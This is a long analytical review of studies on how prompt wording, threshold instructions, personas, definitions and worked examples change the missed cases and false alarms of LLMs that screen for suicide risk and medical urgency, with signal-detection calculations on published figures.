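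A model can also rank conversations well by risk and still miss severe cases. *MHDash* (Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on AI-generated conversations based on posts that psychology experts had labelled. It used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to measure how well each model ordered the conversations by risk. The model with the best ranking, a small one trained for the task, missed every severe case.

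### Several wordings, several runs

Each instruction needs several paraphrases to separate the effect of its threshold from the effect of incidental wording. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three for each of their conditions. Keeping the threshold the same across paraphrases takes some care, because similar phrases such as "clear evidence" and "conclusive evidence" can require different amounts of evidence.

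*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how LLMs make decisions, shows one way to check whether rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. An LLM rewrote each of 285 prompts, and separate checks tested whether the rewrites kept the meaning and the task's constraints, used natural English, and really changed the wording. Each of the four models tested then received the 262 passing rewrites four times, and none showed a statistically reliable shift from its original answers. The result is reassuring about those rewrites, but it doesn't establish that rewording is harmless in general.

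In *What Did I Do Wrong?*, Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of how much a model's answers vary when the prompt is rephrased. They call it sensitivity, but it is unrelated to a screening test's sensitivity, which here would be the share of suicidal messages caught. They run each text under 30 rephrasings of the prompt and calculate how evenly the answers spread over the possible labels. With two labels, a message that gets FLAG all 30 times scores 0, one that gets it 27 times scores 0.47, and one that gets it 15 times scores 1. The measure doesn't require clinicians' labels, so researchers can use it to find unlabelled messages whose outcome depends on phrasing. On a yes/no task about whether one sentence follows from another, adding one example per label to the prompt cut Llama 3's average score from 0.157 to 0.048.

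Some of this instability comes from prompts that give too little instruction. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that named the task and the permitted labels. When the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B had to write out whether a film review was positive or negative, its accuracy averaged 14% under the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 15 points between prompts. Under the fuller prompts it averaged 91%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point. Much of the failure came from replies that contained no usable label. The advantage was less consistent when the researchers compared the labels' probabilities directly, and on news articles the fuller prompts sometimes did worse. The study used small models and easier tasks than suicide screening. Still,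 a bare neutral prompt is a poor baseline, because adding any clear instruction could improve the answers, whatever threshold it sets.

Repeated runs address a different source of variation, which is that the same prompt can give the same message a different answer each time. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but may not remove it. Errica and colleagues used zero temperature and a fixed random seed, and they describe this set-up as only "quasi-deterministic". Few medical studies check for this variation. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* found that only 10 of 36 radiology studies in one group had repeated their queries, and only two had addressed temperature.

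Rerunning a prompt can't replace testing paraphrases of it, because a result can be stable across runs and still depend on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked LLMs to prioritise genes from experimental data. Two similar prompts produced different lists, even though each gave nearly the same list every time.

With several paraphrases, the researcher can compare the gap between thresholds with the spread within each one. If five conservative wordings catch between 128 and 147 of the 200 suicidal messages and five hypersensitive ones catch between 179 and 192, the threshold clearly matters. If the ranges were instead 120 to 175 and 150 to 190, a study with one prompt of each kind could find a large effect, no effect or a reversed one. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) recommends combining results across paraphrases because averages are more stable than the score from any single prompt.

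### How few positive messages limit the answer

Sensitivity is calculated only from the messages that clinicians labeled positive, which are often the smaller group. A sensitivity of 69% measured on 200 suicidal messages has a 95% confidence interval of about 62% to 75%. If the model caught 14 of 20 suicidal messages, the interval would run from 48% to 85%. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points takes about 140 suicidal messages, no matter how many other messages the set contains.

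Some published figures are based on far fewer cases. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 150 conversations, of which about eight were severe, judging by the percentages they report. Four of their models caught every severe case, but with so few cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 68%. Krishnan and colleagues had 54 posts at the level that includes passive ideation. If a model labelled half of these correctly under a given prompt, that result would be uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

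Small sets can also make the harm of a hypersensitive prompt look more certain than its benefit. In the screener example, the rewritten prompt caught 19 of 20 suicidal messages instead of 16, but raised 24 false alarms among 80 other messages instead of 8. If the new prompt flagged everything the old one had, it caught three suicidal messages that the old one missed, and the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.25. The less strict mid-p version, which *TRIAGE* describes as often preferable in small samples, gives 0.125. Neither is strong evidence that sensitivity rose. The exact test needs at least six disagreements before its p-value can fall below 0.05, even when they all go in the same direction. For the 16 extra false alarms, the exact p-value is about 0.00003.

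Running the 20 suicidal messages ten times each produces 200 answers, but they still concern only 20 messages. Analysing them as 200 independent cases would give an interval that is much too narrow.

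## What happens when only the threshold wording changes?

Changing only the threshold wording can take an LLM screener from missing most at-risk conversations to missing none. Few researchers have tested this on clinician-labelled messages, but one team used 200 conversation segments from a mental-health chatbot already in use. Five clinicians independently labelled each segment for suicide or crisis risk. The team then ran a single LLM, with no extra training, under five increasingly sensitive prompts. The least sensitive prompt missed 87% of the segments that the clinicians' consensus marked as risky. The miss rate fell with each step, and the two most sensitive prompts missed 1.1% and none, but the false-positive rate rose.

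A miss rate of zero doesn't by itself make a good screener, because a prompt that flagged every segment would achieve it too. The set was also small. A sensitivity of 98.9% probably means one miss among about 90 risky segments, and a perfect score on 90 segments is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 4%. If there were about 90 risky segments, they made up nearly half the set, almost certainly a much higher share than in the chatbot's daily use.

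### A nudge towards the higher level

Krishnan and colleagues tested a much milder instruction and found a much smaller effect. They collected 516 Reddit posts by hand over one week in May 2026. As they went, they favoured posts that seemed to belong to the scarcer severity levels, so the proportions at each level don't reflect the forum. A psychiatrist placed 127 posts at the lowest level, 54 at the level that includes passive ideation, 123 at the level for active thoughts with signs such as a method in mind, and 212 at the top level for attempts and immediate danger.

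Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated every post under three prompts, at temperature zero and with its safety filters off. The first was the psychiatrist's standard prompt. The second, which the paper calls "Conservative" although it leans towards flagging, added an instruction to choose the higher of two adjacent levels when uncertain, for clinical safety. The third, "Contextual", directed the model to pay special attention to urgent language, signs of an imminent act, access to means, and protective factors such as social support.

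| Prompt | Macro F1 (95% interval) | High-risk F1 | Adjacent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.508 (0.467–0.544) | 0.776 | 88.4% |
| "Choose the higher level" | 0.526 (0.483–0.565) | 0.818 | 90.7% |
| Contextual | 0.512 (0.472–0.549) | 0.780 | 88.0% |

High-risk F1 changed the most. It treats the top two levels as positive and the bottom two as negative, so it is the closest measure to a decision about whether to act. The Contextual prompt, a rough control for adding text of any kind, barely changed the scores. This makes it more likely that the instruction to go higher caused the rise, though one run of one wording isn't enough to confirm it.

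The number of posts at each error size can be calculated from the model's accuracy, adjacent accuracy and average error. Under the standard prompt, the model rated 265 posts correctly, 191 one level off, 52 two levels off and 8 three levels off. With the instruction to go higher, the figures were 274, 194, 39 and 9. Most of the improvement came from fewer two-level errors. Raising a rating can only shrink an error if the original rating was too low, so the model had probably underrated some serious posts under the standard prompt.

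The gain of nine correct posts is weak evidence by itself. It would be statistically significant under McNemar's test only if there were fewer than 17 posts that one prompt got right and the other got wrong, and there may well have been more.

Even with the added sentence, the model gave the most serious level to only 94 of the 212 posts that the psychiatrist had placed there. It rated the other 118 too low, and they account for almost half of its 242 errors. The published F1 scores imply that the model gave the top level to only about 110 to 125 posts in all, still far fewer than the psychiatrist's 212. The added sentence can't help when the model is confident about a level that is too low.

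### What the F1 scores leave open

Krishnan and colleagues conclude that wording matters only modestly, and they take the spread of about 0.02 in macro F1 as a sign that their clinical framing is "robust to paraphrase". But the instruction to go higher is meant to change the answers, so it is not a paraphrase, and F1 may not show how much the answers changed.

The high-risk split has 335 positive posts and 181 negative ones. Suppose that the standard prompt produced 110 misses and 20 false alarms, which gives the published F1 of 0.776. At least two quite different results under the second prompt would then give 0.818:

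| Supposed result | Misses (of 335) | False alarms (of 181) | High-risk F1 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 110 | 20 | 0.776 | 1.7 |
| "Higher" prompt, only the threshold moves | 83 | 29 | 0.818 | 1.7 |
| "Higher" prompt, discrimination improves | 90 | 19 | 0.818 | 1.9 |

In the first case, the operator catches 27 more serious posts but gets nine more false alarms. In the second, the operator catches 20 more with no extra false alarms. Misses fall in both cases, as one would expect from an instruction that only pushes judgements upwards. Telling which case is closer to what happened would require the four counts for each prompt.

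The experiment also did not test the opposite instruction, to choose the lower level when uncertain. Testing both could show whether the model follows the direction of the wording or just responds to being told that something is important.

The two experiments are compatible because they tested different changes. The first changed a strict prompt to an extreme one for deciding whether risk was present, while the second added a tie-breaker to a prompt that already defined four levels. Neither result gives a general size for the wording effect, which depends on how strong the wording is and how many messages lie near the cut-off.

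### Evidence from other tasks

An LLM that checks academic references for fabrications can make the same two kinds of error as one that screens for mental-health problems. It can miss a fake or wrongly flag a real paper. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested four versions of a prompt on four models, using 150 references, of which 81 were false or wrong in some detail and 69 were correct. Compressing the instructions produced the largest change. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 58.0% of the correct references under the standard prompt and 21.2% under the compressed one, but its detection rate also fell, from 91.4% to 72.0%.

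This was mostly a change of threshold, according to the formulas for d' and c. GPT-5.1's criterion rose from −0.8 to +0.1, while d' rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The terse prompt was a shorter version of the same request and didn't tell the model to demand more evidence. An operator who shortens a screening prompt to save money could therefore change the model's threshold unintentionally.

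Another version encouraged the model to answer UNCERTAIN when it couldn't tell. GPT-5.1's reported false-positive rate fell to 25.0%, but that figure excludes the uncertain answers, which made up 19.3% of the total. The published rates imply that 13 of these were for correct references. If those 13 counted as false positives because a person had to check them, as Madeyski and colleagues recommend for unusable replies, the rate would be 39%. The wording still helped, but about two-fifths of the apparent improvement came from leaving out references the model had marked UNCERTAIN.

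Kim and colleagues also used a program to improve the prompt for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, by repeatedly revising the wording in response to the model's mistakes. On references the program had never used, the rate of wrongly flagged papers fell from 46.8% to 22.4% and detection fell from 87.1% to 74.6%, so discrimination (d') rose from 1.2 to 1.4. The larger Claude Opus 4.7 had a d' of 2.1 with the original prompt. In this case, changing the model improved discrimination far more than optimising the wording did.

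A prompt can also reduce false alarms without asking for less caution. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, gave ten ChatGPT models 45 symptom descriptions that patients had posted online. The models had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary appointment or self-care. Two physicians had agreed on the right answer for each case. Across all the prompts, 88% of the models' errors were recommendations for more urgent care than the patient needed.

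The standard prompt defined the three options and asked for an answer. Two longer prompts added instructions to reason in ways psychologists have observed in people deciding under uncertainty. In one, the model had to look for a similar typical case, imagine acting on the usual decision and test whether that would work. In the other, it had to form an interpretation of the case, question it and consider alternatives.

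| Prompt | Self-care cases correct | Ordinary appointments correct | Emergencies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.4% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Compare with typical cases | 29.8% | 82.0% | 98% |
| Question the interpretation | 24.6% | 82.8% | 99% |

On average, the models sent fewer people to a doctor unnecessarily, with little sign of more errors elsewhere. This looks more like the models getting better at telling cases apart than a moved threshold. But some models may have become less accurate on other cases. With the typical-case prompt, GPT-4.1 went from recognising no self-care cases to recognising 43.8%, while its accuracy on cases that needed an appointment fell from 90.0% to 83.3%.

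The study also included only two emergencies, too few to show that the new prompts were safe, and only 13 self-care cases. The 27.3% to 32.3% interval for the best self-care result is too narrow because it treats 1,300 repeated answers about the same 13 patients as independent.

Gökmen, Maden and Zengin (2026), in *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, found that the audience named in the prompt also affected the number of missed cases. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Instant) 24 invented cases with warning signs that called for urgent assessment. It failed to clearly recommend urgent assessment in 10 cases when the prompt said it was answering a patient, in 6 when it was supporting a general physician, and in 3 when it was supporting an orthopaedic surgeon.

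None of these prompts set a threshold, and they differed in more than the audience. The patient version asked for friendly language, and the surgeon version asked whether "urgent escalation" was needed. The surgeons who rated the replies also counted reassurance that might delay care as a failure, so some of the difference may come from a gentler tone rather than a different judgment of urgency.

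The two medical studies differ on how cautious GPT-5.2 Instant is. It never recommended self-care under Kopka and Feufel's standard prompt, but Gökmen and colleagues found that it underestimated how urgent some cases were. The studies used different cases and prompts, but a model could easily be overcautious about whether someone needs a doctor and not cautious enough about how soon. A suicide screener might likewise flag ordinary sadness while underrating immediate danger. Telling it to be more sensitive would then make it flag more ordinary sadness and might not stop it underrating the danger.

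Changing the definition of a case can have an even larger effect. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* used an LLM-based classifier to identify discussions of mental health in 620,699 chatbot conversations. The classifier counted 0.21% of them under a conservative definition, which required the person to be explicitly seeking help, and 4.90% under an expansive one, 23 times as many. Like replacing "suicidal thinking" with "distress" in a screening prompt, switching definitions changes what counts as a case rather than how much evidence is needed to identify one.

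### The same words in different models

Models given identical instructions can differ in how readily they flag a crisis. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) used three models to assess 3,000 chatbot replies from scripted conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching, including whether the conversation showed a crisis. With the same prompt and temperature, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged a crisis in 16.2% of items, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12.0% and GPT-5.4-mini in 10.7%. All three gave the same answer on 93% of items, so the differences came from the other 7%.

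A psychologist had also rated 173 of the items and found a crisis in 12:

| Model | Missed (of 12) | Flagged without the psychologist's agreement (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 15 |

Twelve crises are too few to rank the models by misses. Their false-alarm rates differ more clearly, and a model's current rate affects how many false alarms a new instruction would add. Suppose a more sensitive prompt lowered every model's cut-off by half a standard deviation. Under the bell-curve model, the false-positive rate would rise from 3% to about 9% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 9% to about 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator using Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have almost twice as many extra false alarms to review as one using GPT-5.4-mini.

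The reference-checking experiment shows this with actual wording changes. The table below compares the standard prompt with the one that encouraged UNCERTAIN answers. It excludes those answers, as Kim and colleagues did. A positive shift in c means the model's threshold for flagging rose.

| Model | Standard: detected / wrongly flagged | UNCERTAIN encouraged: detected / wrongly flagged | Shift in c |
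|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.5% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 60.0% | +0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.9% / 12.1% | 66.7% / 1.5% | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.4% / 58.0% | 80.0% / 25.0% | +0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.9% / 13.0% | 38.3% / 8.7% | +0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by almost the same amount, but the false-positive rate fell by 30 points for DeepSeek and 11 for Claude, because Claude had few false alarms to begin with. Claude lost more correct detections instead. Gemini started with nearly the same false-positive rate as Claude but responded much less, so the starting point explains only part of the difference. The samples are small, and Claude's final false-positive rate represents a single wrongly flagged reference, but the contrast with Gemini also appears in the detection rates.

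A prompt's effect can almost disappear in a new release of the same model. In Kopka and Feufel's study, the prompt about typical cases raised GPT-5.1 Instant's share of correct self-care advice from 5.4% to 33.1%, but raised GPT-5.2 Instant's only from 0% to 3.1%.

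## Does giving the model a cautious or bold persona have the same effect?

A cautious or bold persona usually changes fewer decisions than an explicit rule about evidence, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. In one set of medical tests, some models chose emergency care more often with a cautious persona than with a bold one, while others chose it less often.

With a persona, unlike with threshold wording, the model must infer how much evidence a flag needs from what it has learned about people in that role. The role may also suggest how common serious cases are, since emergency physicians, for example, see many of them. An instruction for doubtful cases, such as "choose the higher level", leaves the model much less to infer.

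Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested both a persona and an explicit rating rule. Eleven open models rated 189 interview transcripts on an eight-question depression questionnaire, where a total of 10 or more counted as a positive screen. Compared with a plain request to complete the questionnaire, casting the model as "an experienced psychiatrist" changed a median of 7% of the screening decisions, or about 13 people. Telling it to rate only symptoms the person had explicitly reported, and to treat the rest as absent, changed 21%, or about 40 people. On 86 new interviews, the persona changed 6% of decisions and the explicit rule changed 23%. The rule lowered the share of people flagged in 10 of the 11 models.

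When Lin made every version select the same number of people, the persona still changed 8% of the selections. Its effect therefore seems to come largely from changing how the models ranked people for depression, rather than from moving the cut-off. The effect was also smaller than that of reversing the order of the answer letters, which has no clinical meaning but changed 20% of decisions. The models were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, and their decisions were checked against participants' own questionnaire answers, not a clinician's judgment.

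### One sentence in front of a triage task

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of medical personas. The researchers varied one sentence in the system prompt, "You are a ...", and kept everything else the same. The roles were an emergency department physician, a bold and a cautious version of that physician, an emergency department nurse, and a "helpful assistant". They also included a condition with no persona.

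The five models, all built for medicine, were four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, which reasons before it answers, and MedGemma-27B, which does not. Each had to choose whether a patient should stay home, seek routine care or seek emergency care. They did this for 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) and for 201 routine cases described by their symptoms.

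The medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases and lowered it by about 10 points on the routine ones. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that personas act as "behavioral priors" whose value depends on the setting. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the roles made the models more likely to answer "emergency".

Suppose a model with no persona sends 62% of true emergencies and 5% of routine cases to emergency care, and a medical role raises those shares to 82% and 15%. Accuracy rises by 20 points on emergencies and falls by 10 points on routine cases, but d' stays at about 1.95, so only the threshold has moved. With the study's mix of cases, the share of all patients sent to emergency care would rise by 19 points, compared with the largest rise the study reports for a medical role, 21 points. This invented example doesn't prove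 that a moved threshold caused the study's results, but it shows that the accuracy figures aren't evidence of better medical judgment.

Abdullahi and colleagues define risk propensity as the share of cases given the top urgency, whatever their true severity. The cautious physician persona did not have a higher risk propensity than the bold one in every model, as it should have if "cautious" meant "escalate when unsure". Risk propensity was 0.72 for cautious and 0.69 for bold in HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, but 0.85 for cautious and 0.87 for bold in MedGemma-27B. It was also higher for cautious in the 7B HuatuoGPT model and higher for bold in the 8B model. In three of the five models, both personas had a slightly higher risk propensity than the plain emergency physician, so the two adjectives can't be relied on to shift it in opposite directions.

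The differences are small, since 0.03 of 1,667 cases is about 50 patients. The researchers tried only one wording of each persona, so some of the variation may come from incidental features of the prompt. Every prompt also told the model not to speculate beyond the information provided, which may have limited how far a persona could shift the answer. Even with these caveats, an operator can't rely on "cautious" as a control, because the direction of its effect isn't known in advance.

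Some personas also affected the written answer more than the underlying probabilities. Abdullahi and colleagues compared the letter each model wrote with the letter it had given the highest probability. On routine cases, medical roles lowered agreement between the two by about 20 points in some smaller models. An operator who tuned a cut-off on the probabilities would then be adjusting something that no longer determined the written answer.

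### Why the error ratio can't show whether misses fell

The study's second measure, risk sensitivity, is the number of over-triage errors (too much urgency for a low-risk case) divided by the number of under-triage errors (too little for a high-risk case). This is different from the sensitivity of a screening test. For HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, the ratio was 0.01 with the plain physician persona, or about 100 under-triage errors for every over-triage error, and 0.14 with the cautious physician persona, or about seven for every one.

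That sounds like a safer model, but a ratio can rise because its top number grew or because its bottom number shrank. In this invented example, three quite different changes double it:

| Result | Over-triage errors | Under-triage errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain physician | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Cautious, fewer misses | 10 | 50 | 0.2 |
| Cautious, same misses, more false alarms | 20 | 100 | 0.2 |
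| Cautious, more of both | 40 | 200 | 0.2 |

Only the first of the three cautious results would help patients. The ratio also depends on the mix of cases. There were seven times as many emergency patients as routine ones, so the models had far more chances to under-triage than to over-triage, and the same model would score differently in a family doctor's practice. Risk propensity has a related weakness, because extra escalations may be true emergencies or false alarms. Separate counts of under-triage and over-triage for each persona would show how it changes missed cases and false alarms.

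This evidence all concerns suspected strokes and general symptoms. The stroke records included vital signs and medical history, while a suicide screener may have only a sentence or two from a stranger. It seems reasonable to infer that "cautious" has no fixed meaning to a model in suicide screening either, but the evidence gives little indication of how large the effect would be.

### A psychologist role on suicide-related posts

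One experiment changed only the role in prompts about suicide-related text. In *Supervised Learning and Large Language Model Benchmarks on Mental Health Datasets*, Qi, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked four models to sort 250 Chinese social media posts into high and low suicide risk. Annotators with backgrounds in clinical psychology or counselling had labelled the posts. The posts came from a blog where people go to express distress, so most of the low-risk posts were not cheerful either. One prompt only stated the task, and another first told the model to act as an experienced psychologist.

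The number of errors of each kind can be calculated from the published recall figures, which are averages over five runs at different temperatures:

| Model | Misses, of 124 (basic → psychologist) | False alarms, of 126 (basic → psychologist) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6 → 3 | 88 → 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15 → 5 | 101 → 104 |
| GLM-130B | 5 → 6 | 99 → 94 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 78 → 80 | 20 → 24 |

GPT-3.5 shows the only sizeable change. With the psychologist role, it missed ten fewer high-risk posts but raised about three more false alarms. Its d' rose from 0.3 to 0.8, so the role improved its ability to tell high-risk from low-risk posts as well as lowering its threshold. It still flagged more than four in five of the low-risk posts. GLM-130B flagged slightly fewer posts with the role, and ChatGLM2-6B had slightly more misses and false alarms. Telling GPT-4 that the posts came from social media, without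 giving it a role, led to 3 misses and 85 false alarms, which was at least as good as its result with the psychologist role.

These models are several generations old, and changes of two or three posts mean little. In the table, the choice of model mattered much more than the role. ChatGLM2-6B missed most of the high-risk posts under either prompt, while the other three models flagged nearly every post.

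In a different task, identifying distorted patterns of thinking, GPT-4 found 57.5% of the labelled distortions when given the role of a psychologist and 59.7% without it. Its precision was almost the same, so it was assigning slightly fewer labels with the role. These figures, from Qi and colleagues, don't support their suggestion that framing a model as a psychologist may make it "hyper-vigilant".

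A psychiatrist role can make a model less likely to flag symptoms. Kim, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety in chronic diseases*, used 606 messages that patients with diabetes had sent to their clinics, with psychiatrist-confirmed labels. When the models scored each message on a four-item questionnaire for depression and anxiety, the persona raised precision and lowered recall. When they answered yes or no, F1 fell in three models (from 0.93 to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 405B) and rose in one. However, the persona prompt also included other instructions, such as to think step by step, so the role itself may not have caused these changes.

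Prompts often combine a role with instructions about how to judge risk. The suicide-risk prompt in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations with an AI therapist, tells the model that it is an expert clinical psychologist, that false positives are "deeply harmful" and that false negatives can have "huge adverse consequences". The prompt in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) tells the model that it is a "highly skilled psychological analyst" and must look for a "credible threat or expression" of suicidal intent. Because both prompts include these other instructions, their results don't isolate the effect of the role.

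The same gap exists in research on counselling chatbots. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling*, a systematic review, found that 18 of 20 studies used persona prompts, but none systematically measured the effect of prompting by itself. It is also hard to find studies that test a crisis-counsellor or layperson role on suicide-related text and report both missed cases and false alarms. This may be partly because most evaluations report general classification scores instead of sensitivity and specificity at clinically meaningful thresholds, as *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) describes.

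### Personas for the writer

Some researchers use "persona" for a description of the person who wrote the message, which is part of the evidence the model judges rather than a role for the model to adopt. "You are an anxious psychiatrist" and "The writer of this post is an anxious person" might both lead the model to flag more posts, but for different reasons.

*Personality-Aware Suicide Severity Level Detection Using Large Language Models* (Shum, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) tested the second kind. It used about 1,200 short posts from r/SuicideWatch, which trained psychologists and C-SSRS assessors had rated from 0 to 6. The prompt told the model that the writer was high or low in one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which gave ten profiles.

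The effects on weighted F1, an average that weights each severity level by its number of posts, varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.45 with no profile and did worse with all ten, falling to 0.27 when the prompt described the writer as low in neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety that psychologists have linked to suicidal thinking. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.65 to 0.68 when the prompt described the writer as high in neuroticism, while Qwen2.5 72B rose from 0.63 to 0.68 when it described the writer as low in neuroticism. GPT-5-mini stayed between 0.73 and 0.75 throughout.

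Shum and colleagues take the gains as a sign that models can use the link between personality and suicide, but the evidence for this seems weak. Nobody had measured the writers' personalities, and every post in a given run got the same profile, so the profile couldn't help the model tell one writer from another. The two best results also point in opposite directions. The Qwen gain has a p-value of 0.0497, and ten independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about 40% of the time. A profile may have moved all the ratings up or down, which sometimes brings them closer to the assessors' labels, but weighted F1 can't show whether misses or false alarms changed.

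The message itself can also contain facts about the writer. *CompAIssionate Other* (2026) compares chatbot replies to the same distressed post when the writer discloses different identities. In one pair, the model told a writer who said "I'm straight" that they carried shame about their emotions, but told one who said "I'm bisexual" that the shame was about their bisexuality. The experiment examined replies rather than screening decisions, but a screener reads the same disclosures.

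### Is a persona worth having anyway?

The best argument for medical personas is that clinicians preferred the replies those personas produced. Abdullahi and colleagues showed three clinicians pairs of replies to risky medical questions, one from a medical persona and one from a non-medical condition, without saying which was which. Among judgments made with at least 50% confidence, the clinicians chose the medical persona's reply as safer 77.5% of the time, and among those made with at least 70% confidence, 83.0% of the time.

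This result is somewhat more impressive because of how the researchers chose the 50 pairs. Three LLM judges had agreed unanimously on every pair, favouring the medical persona in half of them, so clinicians who merely agreed with the LLMs would have preferred that persona only about 50% of the time. But the clinicians had co-authored the paper, the researchers had chosen pairs with a clear contrast, and the clinicians agreed with each other only moderately. They also judged written advice, and a model can give better advice without being any better at deciding who needs help.

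Personas may work well with other material in the prompt. Kim and colleagues found that the psychiatrist persona mostly improved F1 on the patient messages when the prompt included worked examples, by up to 0.09.

However, a professional role can introduce behavior that the operator did not ask for. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) reports that models told to act as a therapist sometimes treated religious practices as possible psychiatric symptoms, and stopped when the role was removed. In a screener, this could concentrate false alarms among religious people, which an overall false-positive rate would not show. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) found that personas can improve classification on socially sensitive tasks but often make the model's explanations worse, which matters if a moderator relies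 on the explanation to decide what to do with a flag.

A persona can also make a model sound safer without making its decisions safer. In the medical study, LLM judges often rated the cautious physician persona's replies as safer than the bold persona's, but the cautious persona did not reliably lead to more escalation in triage. An operator who read a few careful-sounding replies could easily conclude that the screener was missing fewer people.

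## Do definitions, examples and context matter more than attitude?

Telling a model what to look for may reduce both missed cases and false alarms by helping it separate suicidal messages from unhappy ones. Instructions about how cautious to be usually can't reduce both. The evidence that definitions do so is limited, because most studies changed the definition along with something else. Context also matters. In several experiments, adding a fact or lengthening the conversation changed the errors substantially while the instruction stayed the same.

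### What a clinical definition adds

Krishnan and colleagues make the boldest claim for definitions, concluding that "the lever that mattered was clinical framing". On their 516 Reddit posts, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.562 with the psychiatrist's one-line definitions of the four severity levels, while OpenAI's moderation tool reached 0.395 at best.

The comparison can't establish that, as the researchers acknowledge in the paper's limitations. The moderation tool is a classifier built to find content that breaks a platform's rules, and the researchers divided its scores into four levels by hand. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a general-purpose LLM with different training. Its prompt contained a role and four short example cases as well as the definitions, and the psychiatrist who wrote it had also labelled the posts. The study lacks a test of the same model with a prompt that names the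 severity scale without defining it.

Results from other models suggest that the definitions explain only part of Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.167 lead over the moderation tool. Gemma 3n, an open model, received the same prompt, including the definitions, but scored 0.456. That is 0.106 below Claude Haiku 4.5, a difference nearly two-thirds as large as the lead.

The gap also depends on what the operator wants to know. The moderation tool was slightly better at identifying which Reddit posts belonged in the top two levels, with an F1 of 0.860 against 0.836, but 65% of those posts were high-risk, which favours a tool that flags freely. On 405 single sentences written by a clinician, a third of them high-risk, the tool's F1 fell to 0.40, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.88.

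### Examples, and the line between distress and suicidal language

Worked examples are easier to test because a researcher can add them without changing the rest of the prompt. Krishnan and colleagues set aside 64 posts, 16 from each level, and showed Claude Haiku 4.5 up to all 64 with the psychiatrist's labels before asking it to rate the other 452. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large errors most, rose from 0.698 to 0.769. This was about three times Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain from the instruction to choose the higher level, though the models and the exact sets of posts were different.

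Macro F1 rose only from 0.555 to 0.567, even though the model rated about 23 more posts correctly. Macro F1 counts every level equally, so the most likely explanation is that the examples helped with the common levels and did little for the rarest one, which includes passive ideation and had only 38 posts in this test. Krishnan and colleagues don't report high-risk F1 for the prompts with examples, so we don't know how the examples affected misses and false alarms.

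In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) first tried GPT-4o mini with prompts that contained no labelled examples. The prompts did not separate suicide-related language well from talk of depression or anxiety, and the researchers abandoned them. This is a reason for caution about prompts without labelled examples, but the researchers tried them on only "several examples" and give no error rates.

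They used a condensed version of their coding manual instead, with eight labelled examples, and ran it on 171,468 messages, searches and other entries from 22 adolescents. Trained staff, rather than clinicians, had labelled 749 of the entries as suicide-related. The model found 86% of these, and 36% of its flags were correct. It caught about 640 entries, missed about 100 and raised about 1,100 false alarms. False alarms outnumbered true cases, even though the model flagged fewer than 1% of the unrelated entries, because unrelated entries were so common.

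A list of words and phrases did better: it also found 86% of the suicide-related entries, but with 57% precision, or about 500 false alarms. Bloom and colleagues had built the list around adolescent slang such as "kms" (kill myself) and refined it on 12,000 other entries, while the model had eight examples. The comparison was uneven, but it suggests that knowing how a particular group writes can help more than a general description of the target.

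The manual's definition was also broad. Staff counted jokes and exaggeration as suicide-related, so "missed the bus kms" was a correct flag. Bloom and colleagues then wrote a second prompt that targeted only sincere, current, first-person suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They applied it to the 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one of their two main groups of adolescents. The prompt included three examples and up to 100 entries the same adolescent had typed around the same time.

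Even with examples and surrounding messages in the second prompt, the model found only 65% of the sincere entries, and only 34% of the entries it flagged were sincere. It had particular difficulty telling "missed the bus kms" from "thinking about kms". Bloom and colleagues did not test the second prompt without its examples or surrounding messages, so either may have helped, but not enough.

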